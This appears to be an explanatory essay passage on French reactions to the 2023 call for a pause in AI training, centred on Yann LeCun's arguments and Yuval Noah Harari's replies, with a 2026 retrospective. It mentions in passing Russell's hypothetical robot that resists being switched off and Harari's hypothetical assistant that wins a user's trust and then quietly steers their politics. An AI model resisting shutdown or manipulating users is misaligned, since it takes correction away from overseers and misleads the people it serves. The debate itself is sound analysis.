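The science-fiction objection persisted in France. Innerarity complained that the call for a moratorium described a fictitious world. La Vie des idées (2025), an online review of ideas, placed the letter's "digital minds" within a mythology of general AI that it traced to the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, and noted that the philosopher Gilbert Simondon had criticised this way of imagining technology as early as the 1960s. In answer to the objection, FLI said that it knew of no natural law that rules out general AI, admitted that it might be wrong, and argued that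 the consequences would be profound if it was right. General AI could be possible even if the idea has long been a myth, so the history of the idea does not refute FLI's answer. FLI's argument does not, however, show that general AI was near.

### The protest of the cited researchers

Some researchers whose work the letter cited similarly complained that talk of distant dangers hides present harm. Reuters reported the reactions of four of them on 31 March. Margaret Mitchell objected to the letter's priorities. Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two of Mitchell's co-authors on the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", criticised the letter on Twitter, where Bender called some of its claims "unhinged". Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had co-written a paper on how existing AI could worsen existential threats, for example by influencing decisions about climate change or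 nuclear war. She said AI did not need human-level intelligence to do this. She also found it "pretty rich" that Musk had signed a warning about untruth, given reports that misinformation had risen on Twitter since he bought it.

Max Tegmark replied that a citation means only that the cited researchers endorse the sentence it supports. This is a weak defence, because that sentence says extensive research shows profound risks from AI "with human-competitive intelligence", and Dori-Hacohen argued that the risks do not depend on such intelligence. Another cited researcher, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety in California, stood by the letter and thought it sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences.

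The signatories had a better reply on present harms in general. FLI called discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, environmental damage and effects on work deeply concerning, and said it had supported the European Union's AI Act. Bengio went further and called the shorter-term risks much more tangible. The disagreement was therefore mostly about emphasis, but emphasis matters in a two-page text, and discrimination does not appear in it.

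### Would a pause hurt Europe?

Other critics worried about falling behind. In the online magazine Atlantico, Thierry Berthier sorted supporters of a pause into four groups: those who wanted time to catch up, those who applied the precautionary principle because they were confused about what general AI is, those who wanted to control all progress, and those who opposed growth and progress altogether. European Scientist's *ChatGPT un nouvel outil au service de l’algorithmocratie* reported his classification and his conclusion that France and Europe had the most to lose with or without a pause, because they were not developing general AI and would depend on those who were. Bengio fits none of the four groups, since he asked for more public money for AI in health and climate research. If Europe was losing either way, Berthier's conclusion was more an argument for European investment than an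 argument against the letter.

In an editorial, European Scientist doubted that a pause would achieve much, citing the Asilomar precedent. Biologists had halted some genetic experiments for 16 months, until American guidelines appeared in 1976, and biotechnology developed anyway. FLI presented the same halt as a success, because it produced rules and the field then flourished. The history supports FLI, whose proposed pause was never meant to stop AI for good. European Scientist also warned that such appeals can give rise to protest movements, as it thought Asilomar had done for biotechnology. Its greatest fear was that ChatGPT would spread its makers' ideology as the new norm.

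### A deputy's question and the ethics committee's opinion

On 13 June 2023 the National Assembly published a written question, *Dérives potentielles de l'intelligence artificielle et de ChatGPT*, from Jean-Philippe Ardouin, a deputy for Charente-Maritime from President Emmanuel Macron's party. Ardouin quoted the letter's passage about systems that not even their creators can control, and said he agreed with it. His quotation has *systèmes numériques* for "digital minds", as does the translation in Les Echos, so he had probably read the letter in French. He described the proposal, slightly inaccurately, as a pause in the development of ChatGPT, and much of his question was about pupils and students who plagiarise.

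Ardouin asked what the government would do to protect internet users, especially young people, but not whether it supported a moratorium. The Assembly has no answer on record. It flagged the question to the government as overdue on 16 October 2023 and withdrew it on 11 June 2024, when his term ended.

Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister to whom Ardouin had written, had already sought advice on generative AI. His ministry asked the national digital ethics committee (CNPEN) for an opinion on 20 February, five weeks before the letter became news, and the committee adopted its Opinion 7 on 30 June. CNPEN's *Systèmes d’intelligence artificielle générative* (2023) contains a diagnosis similar to the letter's. It takes from the philosopher Hans Jonas the idea that technological action moves faster than people's ability to foresee its consequences, and it puts the combination of fast innovation,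 little time for reflection and strong economic interests at the centre of the ethical problem.

The committee's recommendation on speed, however, is addressed to businesses and public authorities, whereas the letter addressed AI labs. The committee asks them to be prudent about how fast they adopt generative AI, and to evaluate systems before and during use. Following that advice would not have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-5, as the pause was meant to do. The opinion and the letter both support watermarks, which the committee wanted the law to require. They differ on model size, because the committee doubted that ever larger models would keep improving. It gave the example of Google's PaLM 2, which had fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than its predecessor.

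The committee also dismissed talk of general AI, which it called an unattainable but always fascinating horizon. It thought the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Google were feeding both fears and hopes, which let them avoid concrete problems and strengthened their position in negotiations over regulation. "Unattainable" was a strong claim, since leading researchers disagreed on the question. The committee was suspicious of the companies' motives, but that suspicion also made it hard to credit a letter that took the prospect of general AI seriously in order to restrain them.

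## Yann LeCun's arguments against a pause

In March 2023 Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. He comes from Soisy-sous-Montmorency, a small town north of Paris, according to ITPro's *Who is Yann LeCun?* LeCun and Bengio disagreed about the letter. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for research on deep learning, according to LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026).

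Meta, LeCun's employer, had a commercial interest in the question, though a less clear one than Musk's. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* explains that the company relied on models such as LLaMA that outsiders can use and adapt. Rules on research would have hindered Meta. But it had nothing as strong as GPT-4, and a six-month ceiling at that level would have helped it catch up. By the reasoning people applied to Musk, Meta should therefore have welcomed the letter.

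*Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of ‘Powerful’ AI* (Yao, 2023) reported LeCun's disagreement in a subheading on 30 March. On 7 April, LeCun and Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, held a YouTube discussion called "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea", which drew thousands of viewers, according to VentureBeat. On 28 April, Le Monde published Claire Legros's interview with LeCun, which Antsiforova and colleagues cite, under a headline about "un nouvel obscurantisme".

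The weekly magazine Le Point then had LeCun debate Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens* and had signed the letter. *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence* (Grallet and Pons, 2023) records the debate, held by video between New York and Jerusalem. An English version was online by 18 May.

LeCun gave his reasons most fully to Ng. *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)* is a speech-recognition transcript heavily edited for readability, so its wording is not exact. Fortune (2023) quoted its central passage in nearly the same words.

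### Products and research

LeCun told Ng that a call to delay research and development struck him as "a new wave of obscurantism". He argued that governments should regulate AI products and leave research alone, because AI harms people through the products companies give them. Governments already check the drugs, aircraft and cars that reach the public, and he said they could do the same for AI. He saw research as a source of knowledge, including the knowledge engineers need to make products safer. He repeated this argument to Le Point, adding that AI products should be certified and that companies should deploy large systems slowly, under the scrutiny of governments and the public.

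LeCun's position that products should be regulated but research should not is closer to the letter than it sounds, since the letter also called for audits and certification. His argument works against the pause only if the pause was a halt to research, and he undercut that premise in the same conversation. He told Ng that OpenAI had turned from a fairly open laboratory into a company that worked mostly for Microsoft and no longer revealed how its products worked. He called its work product development, not research, and left open whether someone should stop product development. By that description, training GPT-4's successor was product development, which he was willing to regulate.

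The remaining disagreement is about when to intervene. LeCun would do so when a product comes out, while the letter called for intervention before a laboratory trains the model. Harari made the stronger case in this exchange, and LeCun's own example supported it. LeCun recalled that Facebook had once asked several democratic governments to define acceptable content on social networks, because it did not think it had the legitimacy to decide. The Trump administration cited the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Only the French government discussed the matter, and no law resulted. LeCun blamed the slowness of governments. Harari answered that democracies normally take decades to understand such changes, which is why he wanted to slow the release of new tools.

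The dispute depends on whether public authorities can judge a product soon enough after its release, and LeCun's story suggests that they often cannot. The story also gives the letter little support, because a society that needs years to reach a judgment will not be ready after a six-month pause.

When an audience member asked about Bengio, a close friend since the 1980s, LeCun attributed their disagreement partly to politics. He thought Bengio considered it intrinsically bad for companies to control a technology for profit, whereas he did not. This fairly describes Bengio's worry about concentrated power but omits the reason Bengio gave for changing his mind, the unexpected speed of progress. Both men opposed secret research. Secrecy also makes products difficult to regulate, since an authority can hardly certify a system whose maker will not explain it. LeCun's remedy was openness. He told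 Le Point that ChatGPT was not currently dangerous, and that if it became dangerous, it would be because outside researchers could not study it.

### Making a machine safe while people use it

Another audience member asked what would make a pause a good idea. LeCun distinguished real harm from imagined harm. If a small trial reveals real harm, he said, the company should stop deploying that product and fix it. The first cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and drove on roads without traffic signals. Engineers and governments fixed these problems step by step. Aviation also became safer gradually, and regulatory agencies eventually took charge. LeCun believes AI is not different in kind from those machines, so people can make it safe in the same way without first halting its development.

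This reasoning depends on people surviving their early mistakes and learning from them. Harari told LeCun that they could not count on this. Industrial societies had also learned by trial and error, he said, and their errors included Nazism, communism and two world wars. He argued that people recovered only because twentieth-century technology was not powerful enough to destroy them. LeCun had remarked that a knife can be used to cook or to kill. Harari replied that a knife cannot decide how it is used, while AI is the first tool that potentially can.

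Harari and LeCun used social networks as a test case. Harari said that Facebook's algorithm, designed to maximise traffic, had learned that hatred increases engagement, and that changing the algorithm later could not undo the political effects. LeCun answered that this described Facebook around 2015. He said the company had measured the effects, found that users were unhappy and rebuilt the ranking. Both accounts can be true. Harari's claim that the algorithms helped to elect Donald Trump is hard to prove, but he only needed to show that a correction can come too late for some of the damage.

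Ng added that governments can make a company shut down its servers, whereas nobody can recall an escaped pathogen, which is why he approved of the limits that biologists had accepted at Asilomar. He thus conceded that society may restrict research when a mistake would be irreversible, leaving only the question of whether AI belongs in that class. Ng thought an AI escaping human control was implausible for decades or perhaps centuries. His safeguard is also hard to apply to the open models that LeCun favoured, because once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy, and an order to the company will not switch that copy off.

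### Seat belts for a car that does not exist

LeCun's technical argument is the easiest to check against later events. He set it out to Ng in roughly these steps:

- Language models learn almost entirely from text and have no experience of the world, so they understand it only superficially. People overrate them because they take fluency for intelligence.
- The models learn very inefficiently. A person reading eight hours a day would need about 22,000 years to get through their trillion or so words of training text, yet a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours.
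- They cannot really plan, and can only produce plans that they have already stored.
- Making them larger will not be enough to reach human intelligence, which will require new ideas.
- Nobody can design seat belts for a car that does not exist, so it is premature to discuss how to make a human-level system safe.

LeCun told Ng there was no question that machines would equal or surpass people in every domain within the next few decades. He differed on this from the French critics who called general AI science fiction or an unattainable horizon. In a France Inter interview summarised by the newsletter parlonsfutur, he described ChatGPT as good engineering but "pas révolutionnaire".

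Bengio's worry about the manipulation of public opinion counters most of LeCun's argument, because a system needs only to be convincing to manipulate people, not as intelligent as a person. Harari described a hypothetical assistant that serves its user well 95 per cent of the time, so that the user comes to trust it, and occasionally nudges the user's politics in the direction its owners want. LeCun's remark about fluency strengthens this worry, since people who mistake fluency for intelligence are easier to mislead.

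Futurism reported that, at a Meta press event in Paris, LeCun agreed with people who called current models unsafe and added that such models were "also not the future". He told Le Point that their basic design would change, with much progress over two to five years. His argument therefore addresses the letter's questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control, but hardly addresses its question about propaganda.

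LeCun did not fear even a superhuman machine. Four years earlier, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had argued in Scientific American that a system would try to dominate only if it had a motive to. They argued that humans have this motive because they are a social species, and that engineers can give machines other objectives. LeCun thought it very unlikely that people would be clever enough to build a superintelligence but unable to give it good objectives.

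Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot is a reply to LeCun's point about motive, because the robot resists being switched off without any wish to dominate. LeCun's account of Facebook complicates his point about objectives. He told Harari that engagement had been "a logical thing to maximize", and the users were unhappy with the result. Facebook could correct the objective afterwards, and the disagreement is over whether the makers of a much more capable system could do the same.

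### The printing press

LeCun supported the charge of obscurantism by comparing AI to printing, which he told Ng had amplified human intelligence. The Catholic Church resisted printing, he said, and it brought religious wars, but it also spread science, the Enlightenment and democracy. The Ottoman Empire stopped it to protect religious orthodoxy and political power, and stagnated intellectually. LeCun argued that AI also amplifies intelligence and might bring a new renaissance, so a society that halts it will suffer similar harm.

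The Church censored printers but was also one of their early customers. Jewish printers were working in Constantinople in the 1490s, but the sultan did not allow a Muslim printer to use Arabic script until the 1720s. Historians disagree about whether there had ever been a formal ban, and the delay alone can hardly explain the Ottoman Empire's decline.

LeCun's comparison has a larger problem of scale. The Ottoman delay lasted more than two centuries, while the proposed pause would have lasted six months or somewhat more and applied only to the largest training runs. Ng argued in the same discussion that a short pause would make little difference on a 50-year road to general AI, and LeCun agreed that the goal was far off. If a pause would make so little difference, it could not also have turned anyone into a backwater. LeCun could have argued that a first halt makes longer ones easier, but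 he did not develop that argument with Ng or Harari.

Harari agreed that printing had contributed to the Enlightenment, but said it had also contributed to European imperialism and the wars of religion. His main answer was that printing presses cannot write books and had not been powerful enough to destroy humanity.

In Le Point, LeCun used the Ottomans to make a different argument, that countries designing AI to control people would "inevitably" fall behind. He said something like this might happen in China. Harari called this wishful thinking. He said Nazi Germany had led the West in rockets and jet aircraft, and had beaten France decisively in 1940 although the economic balance favoured France and Britain. The example shows that a dictatorship can lead in technology for a time, so LeCun's "inevitably" is too strong. As an argument against a pause, the comparison with printing adds little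 to the comparison with cars, because it depends on AI's worst effects being survivable.

### The forecast in 2026

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta (Ngo, *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*, 2026). He is now executive chairman of a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, and still teaches at New York University. AMI Labs pursues an alternative to language models, so he has a business interest in their limits. But Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) points out that he has considered them limited since the beginning of the ChatGPT era, well before he had a company to promote.

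LeCun has barely softened his criticism of language models. NYU's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry Is Heading Toward a “Dead End”* (2026) reports his January warning about the industry's reliance on them. In April he told an audience that "AI sucks" and that systems fool people by manipulating language, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). At the VivaTech fair in Paris in June, he acknowledged that language models were useful, even superhuman at translation and some coding, but French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* also quotes him as saying there was "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them.

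In November, a mathematician working with Claude, Anthropic's language model, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* that Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving and urged people not to give it control. LeCun replied that an AI that still cannot drive is "une drôle de superintelligence" (a funny sort of superintelligence).

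The proof refutes part of what he said in 2023. A system that can only produce plans stored in its memory could not have helped to find a proof that nobody had written. The system's understanding must also be deep enough for serious intellectual work, at least in mathematics. LeCun had already admitted to TIME that the success of language models had surprised people in the field, including him. His seat-belt argument is also weaker, because the powerful systems of 2026 descend from the kind of model covered by the proposed pause, so in 2023 there was already something like a car to design belts for.

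LeCun's main forecast is still open, since it concerned human-level intelligence in every domain. Driving has become a weaker example than housework, because driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. It still works as an example if the car must be able to go anywhere in any conditions, which was the standard he used with Ng.

A defender of LeCun could add that developers have done more than enlarge the models of 2026. They also train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and let them reason at length and use tools. LeCun had ruled out only "simply scaling up" the old design, so his forecast holds as worded. But the new systems still produce text piece by piece, and he had expected a more basic change.

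His point about inefficient learning has held up better. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports on a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted on 29 October, which they say shows that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. If so, there may be a more efficient route to capable machines, but that would not limit what larger models can do. LeCun was also right that OpenAI's lead over its competitors would not last.

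The later success of language models suggests that people who signed the letter because progress was faster than they had expected judged the trend better than LeCun did. It does not show whether a six-month pause in 2023 would have made anything safer.

LeCun has since widened his charge of obscurantism to cover restrictions on finished products. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that in June, when the American government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's models Fable and Mythos 5, he compared the measure to banning the printing press. In 2023 he had wanted governments to regulate such products if they endangered public safety. He can reconcile the two positions by saying that nobody had shown real harm, and he did say "safety yes". But his rule then depends on how much evidence of danger a government needs before it acts, rather than on the distinction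 between products and research.

On 22 November he accused Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, of a new form of "obscurantisme médiéval", after an old video resurfaced of Amodei warning the US Congress about models with freely available weights. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Yann LeCun accuse le patron d’Anthropic de vouloir freiner les modèles d’IA* (2026), LeCun thinks Amodei exaggerates the dangers to keep control of the industry. Amodei had written in July that he did not want to ban such models but wanted safety checks on the most powerful systems. That is close in principle to the certification LeCun recommended to Le Point in 2023.
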